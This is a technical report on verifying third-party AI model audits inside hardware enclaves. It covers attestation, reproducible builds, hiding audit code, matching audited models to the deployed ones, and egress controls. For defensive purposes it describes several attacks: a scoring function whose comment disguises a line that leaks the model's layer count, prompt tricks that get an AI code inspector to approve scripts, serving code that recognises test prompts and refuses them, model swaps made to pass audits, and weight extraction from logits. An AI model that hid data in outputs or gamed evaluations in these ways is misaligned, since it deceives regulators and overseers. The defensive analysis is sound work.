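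In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft standard for key release rules. It is meant for cases where customers want to run a developer's model on their own machines. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, describes the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Each model comes with a manifest that identifies the weights, the approved measurements and the hardware evidence required. The model's builder and the custodian that runs the key release service both sign the manifest.

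The service issues a single-use challenge and checks the reply against the manifest. If the reply matches, the service encrypts the model's key so that only the attested enclave can open it. The enclave must renew its permission on a schedule. If the permission lapses, the enclave must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Siddique notes that a status change in the Python code can't by itself prove that the key has been erased from memory.

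In his public example, the service released the key when the measurement was approved and refused when the measurement had changed and was no longer on the accepted list. But this tested only the software logic. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the quick-start demonstration runs both the service and the supposed enclave in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key.

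The reference software passes all 91 cases in the public test suite, but those cases use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but anyone planning an audit would have to repeat that test on their own hardware.

The manifest's rules protect the model from the customer, but an auditor would need a second set of rules for releasing the prompts.

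### What attestation leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone has to review the code before its measurement goes on the approved list.

Attestation doesn't show where the machine is. An Intel or AMD processor produces the same kind of report in a guarded data centre as in a basement. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second signed statement, from a security chip that the cloud provider certifies, to link the enclave to that provider's premises. A simpler precaution, which *RFC 9334* allows, is for the verifier to accept only particular machines instead of every genuine chip from a manufacturer. A developer could inspect the audit machine, record its identity and refuse to release keys to any other.

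A verifier also cannot tell whether someone has extracted the signing key from the chip. A thief with the key could sign any measurement and any challenge on an ordinary computer, and substitute their own public key. The developer's checks would all pass until the chip maker learned of the theft and revoked the certificate.

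## How can both sides check the audit code?

Attestation gives the developer and the auditor a hash of the audit program, but not the program itself. As Imamura explains in *Attestable Audit* (2026), someone who has only the hash must trust whoever supplied it. Both sides therefore have to read the source code and confirm that it produces the hash in the hardware's report.

### From source code to measurement

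Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to read the enclave program's source code. They want the program to be a generic loader that runs whatever model it receives and contains no secrets of its own, because anyone with the enclave image could extract them. Such a loader seldom changes, so the two sides could reuse one review for many audits.

Whoever compiles the source could still add something to it. If the developer compiles it, the auditor can't be sure that the program doesn't record prompts, and if the auditor compiles it, the developer can't be sure that it doesn't record the weights.

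A reproducible build removes this worry because it always turns the same source code into the same file, bit for bit. Each side builds the program on its own computer and compares the resulting measurement with the one in the attestation report. Every stage has to be reproducible: compiling the code, packing it into a container with its libraries, and packaging the container as an enclave image.

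Most build processes don't produce identical output from the same source code by default. A compiler may record the time or the folder it ran in, which changes the program's hash. If the build script downloads the latest version of a dependency (an outside library the program uses), builds in May and June may also contain different code. Pinning fixes this by listing the exact hash of every dependency. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) relies on pinned dependencies and reproducible builds to let two enclaves rebuild each other's programs and compute the measurement to expect.

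Few enclave projects are reproducible. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce 115 enclave deployments and succeeded with 10. In 88 cases, the developers hadn't published both the source code and a reference to compare it with. Of the other 27, the researchers reproduced seven from public documentation and three more with the developers' help. About a quarter of the sample was academic software, but only 12% of the rest were reproducible. The researchers also interviewed 12 developers, 10 of whom said they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility.

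Many of the identifiable causes of mismatched measurements were mundane. Reproducing the official build of Microsoft's CCF framework required using the same folder name. The documentation for Gramine, the layer that Chrapek and colleagues used to run a model under SGX, named Ubuntu 22.04 as a build platform, but the official release was built on Debian 11. Versions of the MongoDB database and the Nginx web server generated a new certificate during each build, so their measurements could never match. An audit program should instead receive its certificates after attestation.

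The five registers of Intel TDX complicate checking further. Wilde and colleagues matched two of the five for a TDX system from Secret Network but couldn't explain the other three. The choice of build tool seems to matter more than the choice of processor. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used tools such as Nix or Bazel were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no clear build system. The numbers are small, but an audit team starting from scratch has little reason not to use such a tool.

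When a build isn't reproducible, the two sides can use binary analysis tools to compare the program with its source, but this is slow. They can also use an attested build, in which the compiler runs inside an enclave that signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. *Kettle* (2026) describes the trade-off of trusting the enclave's hardware instead of repeating the build. People also need to be able to check the build enclave's own measurement, so at least its image should be reproducible.

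### How far this reaches on a GPU

An audit of a large model needs a lot of software besides the audit program, and some of it is closed.

| Layer | Can both sides read the source? | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Audit program and Linux system | Yes | Rebuild it and compare hashes |
| Open inference server, such as vLLM | Yes | Rebuild it, if they pin its many dependencies |
| Developer's own serving code | Only if the developer agrees | Its hash, unless they can read it |
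| NVIDIA driver | Partly | Rebuild the open part; compare the hash of the rest |
| CUDA libraries, which run the model's arithmetic on the GPU | Mostly no | Compare the hash with NVIDIA's published file |
| GPU firmware | No | NVIDIA's signature and reference values |

An image can be reproducible even if it contains closed files. Both sides can download the same CUDA library from NVIDIA, check its hash and put it in the image, and their images will match. This shows that neither side altered the library, but they still can't read its source code. Using the same file as thousands of other customers is somewhat reassuring, since it would be hard to plant something in it for one audit without other customers receiving it too.

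*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) states that fully transparent attestation means sharing all the deployment code, often including proprietary libraries. Sharing all of it isn't possible on NVIDIA hardware today, so the practical aim is to keep the closed part small and make sure neither side supplied it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest starting from an empty container and adding only the libraries the program needs. The measurement also has to cover those libraries because, as Imamura points out, a library loaded at runtime can change without changing the program's own hash.

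### Approving and logging the code

Once both sides are satisfied, each signs an approval for that measurement, and the key release service refuses any program that doesn't have both signatures. The approval should also name the version of the source code, the build instructions and the permitted form of the result.

Approvals have to be easy to withdraw. Suppose reviewers find a bug that lets an attacker read the enclave's memory. They fix it, but the old version still has a valid measurement and would pass attestation. A host could restart the old version, obtain the keys and use the bug to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about this kind of attack and advise owners to remove an old enclave's access to the keys as soon as they retire it.

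A transparency log helps outsiders check what the two sides approved. It is a public record in which nobody can quietly change or remove an entry. Imamura describes a service proposed by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues that records signed claims about source code, builds and reviews, and returns a receipt for each. Apple uses a similar log for the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers. If a regulator accepts only results from logged programs, the developer and the auditor can't switch to an easier test for one model without leaving a public entry. The entries can be hashes, so logging a program doesn't require publishing it.

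### When both sides want to keep their code secret

All this assumes that the two sides will show each other their code, but the developer may want to hide its serving code and the auditor its scoring method. The developer still needs to know that the auditor's code won't copy the weights out of the enclave, and the auditor needs to know that the serving code won't record the prompts.

Harmful code can look harmless. Suppose the auditor submits this scoring function:

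```python
def score(answers, labels, model):
    hits = sum(grade(a, b) for a, b in zip(answers, labels))
    offset = model.config.num_layers * 1e-9  # avoids a score of exactly zero
    return hits / len(answers) + offset
```

The third line leaks the model's number of layers through the score. If a model with 120 layers gives 412 dangerous answers to 1,000 prompts, the function returns 0.41200012, and the auditor can read the number of layers from the last digits. A reader could miss this because the comment gives an innocent reason for the line and the score is correct to six decimal places. Similar code could reveal the width of the layers, or a few weights at a time.

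A careful reviewer would reject the function because it can access the model, which it doesn't need to score answers. The reviewer would also require the result to be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, which leaves no spare digits.

The developer's serving code can also expose the test prompts. Servers often log failed requests, and many keep recent prompts in a cache to save time. Both are normal in a commercial service, but a log file containing audit prompts would reveal the test if it left the enclave. Even the model file can be a risk. A file in Python's pickle format, long a common way to store weights, can run commands when a program opens it, so the audit program should accept only formats that can't contain code.

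### Ways to check code that someone wants to hide

**Full disclosure.** The two sides can show each other all the audit code. In *ManaTEE*, Sun and Choi describe a framework that started at TikTok and is now open source. It runs an evaluation script both sides have agreed on, and the enclave signs the results along with hashes of the model and the script. Sun and Choi's claim that even a malicious script can't take the model out seems too strong, because the enclave would run the scoring function above as written and sign the result. The protection comes from reading the script and limiting its output.

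Disclosure works well for standard benchmarks, whose scoring code is already public. A developer that wants to hide its serving code could use an open inference server for the audit, but then the auditor would test a somewhat different system from the one customers use.

The auditor can write and debug its code on mock assets, which are stand-ins for the secret files. In a demonstration that EleutherAI describes, the evaluator tested code on mock data and then submitted it to the developer, who could ask for changes or approve it to run on the private data. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, its PySyft software managed the submission, approval and execution of each side's code in the Google DeepMind pilot.

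Mock assets save time and reduce the risk of accidents, but the developer still reads the auditor's code before approving it. A trial run can't rule out code that behaves normally on a mock model but differently on the real one.

Both sides could keep their code secret if a small public program, the harness, ran each secret part in its own sandbox, a closed-off area with no network or disk access.

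- The developer's serving code gets the weights and the prompts. It can only pass answers to the harness.
- The auditor's scoring code gets the answers and the labels, but never the weights. It can only return a whole number from 0 to 1,000.
- The harness moves the data between them, checks that the result has the right form, and wipes both sandboxes at the end.

The two sides then review the harness instead of each other's programs. Parts of this design already exist. Imamura describes Confidential Containers, an open-source system in which a program inside the enclave starts only the containers an agreed policy allows. Shumailov and colleagues suggest checking the output in a separate enclave.

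The serving code is the harder of the two to confine because it needs the GPU, so its sandbox must give it access to NVIDIA's large driver. A flaw in the driver might let the code escape. Sandboxes also don't prevent the secret code from falsifying the audit. The developer's code could recognise test prompts and make the model refuse them, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests, and the auditor's code could miscount the answers.

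A reviewer that both sides trust could read both programs, check them for tricks, and sign their measurements. But the reviewer would also learn both sides' secrets, and its approval would cover only what it had the time and permission to examine.

In 2023 Mithril Security hired the security company Quarkslab for an early review of enclave software for AI. Quarkslab examined BlindAI, an open-source server that ran AI models inside Intel SGX. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023) reported eight findings, none of them critical or exploitable. The most serious, which they rated low, was that someone could exhaust the server's memory by sending it many models. The other seven were informational and included unsigned enclaves, an unmaintained library, and a fixed zero where the attestation code should have used a fresh random number.

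The review covered only the server. The reviewers warned that the client, the program on the user's computer, could easily become a way in for attackers. BlindAI is also a poor guide to a modern audit because it had no GPU stack to check.

Imamura proposes replacing the human reviewer with software. A build enclave signs the hash of the source code together with the measurement of the finished program. A second enclave runs automated checks on the same source and signs the source hash together with the verdict. If the source hashes and build settings match, and the measurement matches the one in the running enclave's report, an outsider knows that the secret program passed those checks. *Attestable Audits* has a similar name to Imamura's design, but it tests models instead of source code.

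Imamura's small prototype runs a syntax check and Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes, on a Python script and signs the result. Bandit would probably miss the scoring function above, because multiplying a number of layers by a constant isn't a known security mistake. The code's owner can also run many checks and show only the favourable results, so Imamura advises the other side to specify in advance which checks it requires.

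### Audits that nobody can write in advance

Some audits don't fit a fixed program. In red-teaming, testers look for ways to make a model misbehave, and each answer affects what they try next. If they only need to talk to the model, the two sides can approve the communication channel without fixing the questions in advance. The auditor sends encrypted prompts into the enclave and receives encrypted answers, and the developer doesn't see either. Because the auditor receives all the model's answers instead of one number, the developer will want to limit how much output can leave the enclave.

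Checking the code is harder when the auditor wants to examine the model's internals, because a researcher may write a new analysis script every hour and each one needs approval. If the developer reads the scripts, it learns what the auditor suspects. If each approval takes a day, the auditor can run perhaps ten scripts in a two-week audit.

### An AI model as inspector

Shumailov and colleagues propose using an AI model as the trusted third party, in what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The two sides agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its users' data insecurely. The model takes the company's code as input and can output only "YES" or "NO".

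In one example, a public model checks the secret parts of an enclave program during attestation and gives a "soft guarantee" that the code doesn't break the user's rules. A model could check an auditor's scripts in the same way. It would read each new script, decide whether the script could reveal anything about the weights beyond the agreed result, and pass or reject it without showing it to the developer.

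The guarantee is soft because nobody can prove that the inspector will judge correctly. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether graphs were coloured so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right only 35% of the time, although it often wrote correct code for the same task. That model dates from 2024 and current ones are far more capable, but a good average score gives little protection against someone who searches for cases the inspector gets wrong.

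Both sides need to be able to inspect the model that checks the audit script, which favours an open model. But a dishonest auditor could then run a copy privately and rewrite a script until it passed, perhaps by adding a comment that causes the model to approve it. One partial defence is to agree on several models and have the enclave pick one at random, so that a script would have to pass all of them to be sure of approval.

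The inspector may also reveal what it reads. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a version of the idea built on an H100 with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to answer questions about a private document without revealing certain sensitive words in it. When prompts were designed to extract those words, 57 to 100% of the undefended models' answers contained some of them. Training the models to resist such attacks and having a second model check each answer, and rephrase it if necessary, cut the rate to about 1%, or up to 3% counting paraphrases and hints.

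Even 1% is too much if an attacker can ask thousands of questions. A fixed list of permitted outputs is safer because each "YES" or "NO" can reveal at most one bit, whatever the model's input.

The two sides also need a procedure for false alarms. If the inspector rejects an honest script, the auditor can't prove the script is harmless without showing it to the developer. The auditor could instead send an explanation or a corrected version into the enclave, but each new attempt is also an opportunity to probe the inspector. A public log of rejected attempts would at least help the developer and the regulator distinguish an auditor who fixed one mistake from one who tried 200 versions. For now, an AI inspector makes more sense as an extra check on code that already runs in a sandbox than as a replacement for the sandbox.

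## Is the audited model the one the public uses?

Both sides can approve every line of the audit program without knowing which model it will test. The program is a generic loader, so its attestation measurement is the same whatever weights the developer sends in. Suppose the public model gives dangerous answers to 400 of the auditor's 1,000 prompts. The developer could send in a copy with extra safety training that gives only 40. If the audit tests for dangerous skills, the developer could send in a smaller, less capable model. Attestation would succeed in either case, and the regulator would get an accurate score for a model the public doesn't use.

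Trask and colleagues describe no step in the Google DeepMind pilot that linked the weights in the enclave to the Gemini model Google offers the public. They also cite a frontier lab that had no need to swap models, because it tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and then published the top scorer.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) provides direct evidence of substitution among resellers. It covers 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer well-known models. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Some services sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3. Resellers can save money by swapping models, whereas a developer would do it to pass an audit, so these figures are weak evidence of how often developers would cheat.

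### Committing to the weights

A developer can commit to one set of weights by publishing their hash before the audit. The audit program hashes the weights it loads and includes that hash in the signed result. If the two hashes match, the enclave tested the weights the developer committed to.

This commitment stops the developer from later attaching the result to another model. Anyone who can hash the production weights, such as a regulator with legal powers, can check whether they match the audited weights. The commitment also discourages testing many variants and publishing only the best result, as long as a public log lists every commitment and its result.

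But the hash doesn't show which file the public servers load, and the weights are only one part of the service. A matching hash can miss several differences:

- System prompts are instructions the developer adds before each conversation. Changing them can make the model more or less willing to help, but leaves the weights untouched.
- Safety classifiers are separate models that block dangerous requests or answers. The developer could switch them on for the audit and loosen them afterwards.
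- Tools such as web search can let a model find information it couldn't recall during the test.
- Routing sends different requests to different models, so the audited model may answer only some of them.

Other changes do alter the hash. Quantising a model stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but completely changes the file's hash. Fine-tuning and routine updates do the same. The new hash shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. Millet's *How to Prevent Cheating in AI Tests* describes an experiment by Mithril Security in which an altered model performed much like the original but claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon.

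Faults in the serving software can also change a model's answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely tokens. Some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, although the weights were correct.

A broader commitment could cover more of the service:

C = H(r || H(weights) || H(system prompt) || H(classifiers) || H(routing and tool settings))

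Here r is a long random number that the developer keeps secret at first. Without it, anyone could guess a short system prompt and check it against the hash. The enclave would then have to run the whole system, which is difficult for tools that need the internet.

### The "Attestable Audits" protocol

*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford, extends the commitment from the audit to everyday use. Its protocol involves a developer, an auditor, a regulator and the model's users. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the audit code and the test data. Each of the protocol's three steps runs in a new enclave, which publishes its attestation.

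1. Prepare (optional). The developer checks the attestation and sends in the encrypted model. The enclave quantises it, returns the smaller copy encrypted, and publishes a signed statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
2. Audit. The developer sends in the model, and the auditor sends in the code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and publishes the result with a signed statement that names the hashes of the model and the audit. It then shuts down.
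3. Inference. A new enclave downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own attestation. The developer loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the one in those statements. Users can then send in prompts.

The public registry is a transparency log holding the signed statements from the first two steps. A user, or more likely the user's app, checks the serving enclave's attestation, looks up the audit in the log and encrypts a prompt with the enclave's public key. The enclave returns the answer with another signed statement covering the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A user who receives a dangerous answer can take that statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

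The pseudocode for the audit step signs only the hashes of the model and the audit, although according to the text the signed statement also covers the result. Anyone building the system should sign the result too, because otherwise the host could publish a different result next to a valid signature.

The optional first step weakens the guarantee because it lets the developer submit the quantised copy for audit and deploy the full model, on the grounds that one approximates the other. In the prototype, the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to precision and a difference in context size. A model that scores lower on general knowledge may also look less dangerous than the one the public gets, so for a safety audit the developer should submit the exact version it serves.

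### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran three benchmarks in an AWS Nitro Enclave, with 500 prompts each.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nitro Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary machine, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Ordinary machine, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Nvidia L40S GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues give the cost of inference in the enclave as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. But their table shows that 21.7 is the ratio between an ordinary CPU and the GPU, so the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

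Most of this gap comes from using a CPU. A GPU performs far more calculations at once and reads the weights from memory much faster. The L40S cost 2.3 times as much per hour as the enclave's machine but produced 110 times as many tokens. An audit with 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Encryption accounts for little of the gap. The enclave was only about 10% slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, but it needed a rented machine twice the size because the host reserves some cores.

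The researchers expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, but the H100 and B200 measurements described earlier suggest that this estimate is too high.

### Serving the public from enclaves

Attested production servers provide the strongest link to the audit. Their measurement can cover the system prompt, classifiers and routing rules as well as the hash of the weights. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a similar Microsoft Azure service already runs a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt.

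Confidential mode slows a busy server only slightly, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that an H100 handling 64 requests at once lost less than 3% of its throughput. A developer would still have to move its serving fleet to suitable hardware, publish measurements for every software update, and show outsiders what those measurements mean. Users are protected only if their apps refuse to connect to a server that can't prove what it runs.

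### Testing the service from outside

Statistical tests try to detect a substituted model from its answers. Cai and colleagues found that many such tests fail when the swap is subtle. Text classifiers, which can tell different model families apart with about 98% accuracy, did no better than chance at separating models from their quantised copies. Another test compared the distribution of the service's answers with a reference sample. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy, the test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate.

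Word probabilities give a stronger signal, but providers can withhold them. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

The rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each answer with many that the auditor generates from its own copy of the model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, score each answer directly. The auditor sends about 200 ordinary prompts and runs each answer through the claimed model to see how surprising its tokens are:

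z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

For each token, sₜ is the surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise under the model's predictions, and σₜ² is the variance. Honest providers use different randomness settings, which shift all the scores together. The test therefore picks the single temperature, the main randomness setting, that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. It then counts answers with z above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would explain. In the experiments, this limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

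The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints for two open models. In 13 of 16 settings with constructed mixtures, where 10% of answers came from another model, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time. The rank-based test caught none of the 10% mixtures it was tried on under the same rules for honest settings, although this comparison comes from the makers of the rival method. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees.

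The misses matter more for a safety audit. When answers were long, one deployment of the claimed model's previous release was detected at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. Servers running 4-bit copies usually passed when answers were short. None of the substitutes was a copy of the claimed model with its safety training removed, which is the swap a regulator would worry about most. Such a copy might answer nearly all ordinary prompts like the original.

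These tests also need the claimed model's weights, which an auditor of a closed model doesn't have. The auditor could collect answers from the public service and send them to the audit enclave, which would test them against the committed weights and return only the number of suspicious answers. This seems feasible because it needs the same protections as the audit, but it would need its own approved program.

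### Inspecting answers at random

Karvonen and colleagues' method leaves a dishonest provider much less room to cheat. A language model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. A common way to choose a token is to add random noise, g, scaled by the temperature, T, to each score and take the token with the highest total, ℓ + T·g. A random number generator produces the noise from a starting number called a seed. A checker with the same weights, settings and seed can therefore work out which token the server should have chosen.

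More than 98% of tokens matched, but small rounding differences between hardware and workloads prevent a perfect match. Where tokens differ, the checker measures how far the server's token fell short of the expected one. This measure separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens and required no extra computation from the provider. It was less sensitive to small changes when honest servers used different kinds of GPU. With Qwen3-30B, for example, it did not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

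For a closed model, the developer could agree to a rule for choosing seeds and let an audit enclave check a sample of answers. The sample should come from answers that the auditor or volunteers received. If the developer chose the answers or supplied its own logs, it could use the audited model to generate answers that would pass the check.

Suppose a fraction f of answers comes from another model, and the inspector checks n answers at random. If the check can identify any substituted answer, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1% of answers substituted and 300 checked, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In practice, short answers may contain too few tokens for a confident verdict, so the inspector would need to check more of them. The enclave must also have the same system prompt as the server, or answers from the audited model will look wrong.

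### Legal declarations and updates

A developer can also sign a declaration that its public service uses the audited model and settings, and accept a penalty if this is false. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* notes that companies already use written statements, confusingly also called attestations, for annual model reviews and regulatory reports. A declaration can cover routing, tools and anything else that is hard to measure, but it deters cheating only if someone might discover that it is false. It should include the commitment C, so that an investigator has something exact to compare with the production system.

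| Method | What the developer must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attested production servers | Serve users from enclaves | Covers only the traffic those servers handle |
| Text-only tests | Let an enclave score answers against the weights | Can miss close variants |
| Random inspection | Use agreed seeds and disclose its settings | Little protection for rare substitutions unless the sample is large |
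| Legal declaration | Sign it and keep it up to date | Depends on someone finding a breach |

Only the first method requires serving public traffic from enclaves. A developer could publish a commitment and sign a declaration straight away. Random inspection would be the best addition, because it can detect a quantised copy and needs an enclave only for the checks. Text-only tests are a useful fallback if the developer won't agree to seeds. Customers who need proof for every answer could pay for a separate attested service.

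Any of these arrangements needs a rule for updates. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect them using "border inputs", prompts for which two or more next tokens tie as the model's top choice. A small change to the model can change which of these tokens it picks, so an outsider can send the prompts regularly and watch for a shift in the answers, without access to weights or probabilities. The paper reports a cost 30 times lower than existing methods. The method only detects changes since the first set of answers, so the auditor should collect that set in the enclave during the audit. Differences between the enclave's software and the public servers' might then cause false alarms.

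When an update does appear, the auditor can run the same approved program and the same secret prompts on the new version.

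## What can leave the enclave, and can an auditor look inside the model?

Each time an auditor tests a new version of a model, the result reveals some information about the weights and the prompts. This is unavoidable because a score that didn't depend on them would be useless to the regulator. The two sides therefore have to decide how much information may leave the enclave, and in what form. Their decision also determines whether an auditor can study the model's internals, which produce far more data than a test score.

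### How much an output can carry

An output with N possible values carries at most log₂(N) bits of information, however the program computed it. In the earlier example, suppose the model answers each of the 1,000 prompts with 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and has 100 layers that each produce 8,192 two-byte values per token.

| Output | Calculation | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One score from 0 to 1,000 | log₂(1,001) | 10 bits |
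| A pass or fail mark for each prompt | 1,000 × 1 bit | 1,000 bits (125 bytes) |
| All the answers | 500,000 tokens × 16.6 bits | 8.3 million bits (about 1 megabyte) |
| The model's scores for every possible next token | 500,000 × 100,000 × 2 bytes | 100 gigabytes |
| All the activations | 500,000 × 100 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 819 gigabytes |

The answers take up about a millionth as much space as the terabyte of weights, and the activations about four-fifths as much. The assumed 16 kilobytes of activations per token is realistic. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes saving the activations of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model, for 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 terabytes after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token.

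Scoring code without a hidden routine leaks far less than these limits allow, because most words in a sentence are fairly easy to guess from the ones before, and an activation isn't a copy of a weight. The limits matter when the code contains a hidden routine that packs weights into the output. A thief would then need about a million audits to get the whole file out at one megabyte per audit, but only two if the output included saved activations.

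But the size of a leak is a poor guide to the harm it does. A few hundred bytes would be enough to list the number of layers, their width, the number of experts (specialised sub-networks) and the other main design choices, and a competitor might value that list more than a random gigabyte of weights. If a model has fewer than 256 layers, eight well-chosen yes-or-no answers reveal the exact number. The auditor's secrets are small too. One megabyte could hold a third of the prompt file, or probably all of it after compression.

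### Rules for what leaves

Egress controls are the rules and filters that limit what leaves the enclave. The two sides can write these rules into the audit program, so that the program's measurement covers them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, discuss added noise, bandwidth limits and role-based release as ways to protect the outputs of general-purpose AI (GPAI) audits. An audit would probably need several controls, because each has gaps.

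A fixed output format, such as a whole number from 0 to 1,000, is the strictest control. The format also has to cover failures. When two matrices have incompatible dimensions, common AI software prints those dimensions in an error message, which would reveal the width of a layer. An error involving a prompt may print the prompt. The program should replace every such message with a single code meaning "failed".

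Size budgets help most against theft of the weights. With a limit of one megabyte a day, a terabyte of weights would take about 2,700 years to leave, but 300 bytes of architecture details would take less than half a minute at the same steady rate. A single budget also has to cover all audits of a model, since an auditor could otherwise collect ten bits at a time from many slightly different tests.

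Aggregation combines many marks into one number, which hides how the model did on each prompt. It works badly for small groups of prompts. If the program reports a score for each type of hazard, and only one prompt is about nerve agents, the nerve-agent score is that prompt's mark. The two sides could set a minimum group size, say 20 prompts.

Adding random noise to the score can hide individual marks even from someone who compares several reports. The usual mathematical form of this is differential privacy. If one prompt can change the count of dangerous answers by at most 1, the program adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 0.1, the noise would typically move a count of 412 by about 14 in either direction. A test with 1,000 prompts already has a sampling error of about 16, so the loss of accuracy seems tolerable. But averaging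 the scores from 100 repeats of the audit would cut the noise to a tenth, so the program has to limit repeats or return the same noisy score each time.

Delaying a result's release gives people time to check it before it leaves the enclave. Releasing results at a fixed hour also prevents the length of the run from revealing any information. The developer might want results held until after the model's launch, but a regulator deciding whether to allow that launch couldn't wait that long.

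Human review is useful for short reports but much less useful for full answers. A thousand answers of 500 tokens come to roughly 375,000 words, which would take a fast reader about 25 hours. The reader would notice a pasted prompt or a table of weights, but not a code hidden in the choice of synonyms. The reviewer also sees everything in the output, so the developer's staff can't review answers that reveal the prompts.

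Trask and colleagues describe a rule that lets each side redact parts of its program if the redacted parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can use the network. This closes the direct routes out of the enclave, but information can still leave through the result. They say the list for the auditor's code must therefore also exclude functions that leak the developer's intellectual property. Such a list is hard to define because the leaky scoring function shown earlier needed little more than addition and multiplication.

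### Who gets to read the answers

The developer and the auditor can usually both see a single score, but the model's full answers are harder to share. The developer wants them to fix the model, but an answer often repeats much of the question. For example, the developer could roughly infer the auditor's question from a reply that begins by explaining how to avoid detection when ordering a certain chemical. The auditor wants the answers to check the grading, but they may contain dangerous instructions or text from the developer's system prompt.

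PySyft, the software used in the Google DeepMind pilot, lets the parties choose whether one or both of them receive a result. In one of the pilot's tests, staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, decrypted and graded the model's full answers, although Trask and colleagues' diagram of the framework shows only aggregate metrics going to the evaluator. Sharing full answers is reasonable when the developer trusts the evaluator with harmful text.

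Otherwise, a grading model inside the enclave could read the answers and release only the marks. *Auditor in a box* describes a similar working system, in which an open-source language model inside an enclave processes private data by following commands that both parties have agreed on. Nobody outside would see the grading model's mistakes, but the auditor could test it beforehand on answers from a public model, where people can check every mark.

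The developer still needs some examples of what went wrong. The auditor could release ten failed prompts with their answers and then retire those prompts, which would use up 1% of the test. The enclave could also save an encrypted transcript in case of a dispute, which opens only with keys from both sides. A regulator might insist on this, since a score that nobody can investigate is hard to defend in court.

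### Working backwards from outputs to the model

A model's word probabilities reveal more about it than the text it writes does. Tlaie and Farrell cite a 2024 attack that extracted part of a commercial language model through its public interface. The math behind this kind of attack is simple enough to work through with the example model.

In its last step, the model multiplies its final activation, a list of 8,192 numbers, by a matrix. This produces 100,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same 8,192 patterns. Someone who collects 10,000 full lists, which 20 answers would supply, can use standard linear algebra to count the independent patterns, and this count is the width of the model. They can also recover the matrix from the lists, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The matrix has about 819 million weights, less than a thousandth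 of the model.

A provider can block this attack by returning only text, or scores for just a few of the most likely tokens. Commercial interfaces now generally limit scores in this way, so the original attack mostly no longer works for ordinary users. A grey-box audit could make it possible again, because the auditor asks for signals that the provider withholds from the public.

Activations could extend the attack deeper into the model. If a tool saves the inputs and outputs of an internal matrix with a width of 8,192, about 8,192 tokens, or seventeen answers, are enough to solve for the matrix at least approximately. The auditor can use activations safely if the analysis runs inside the enclave and only its conclusion leaves.

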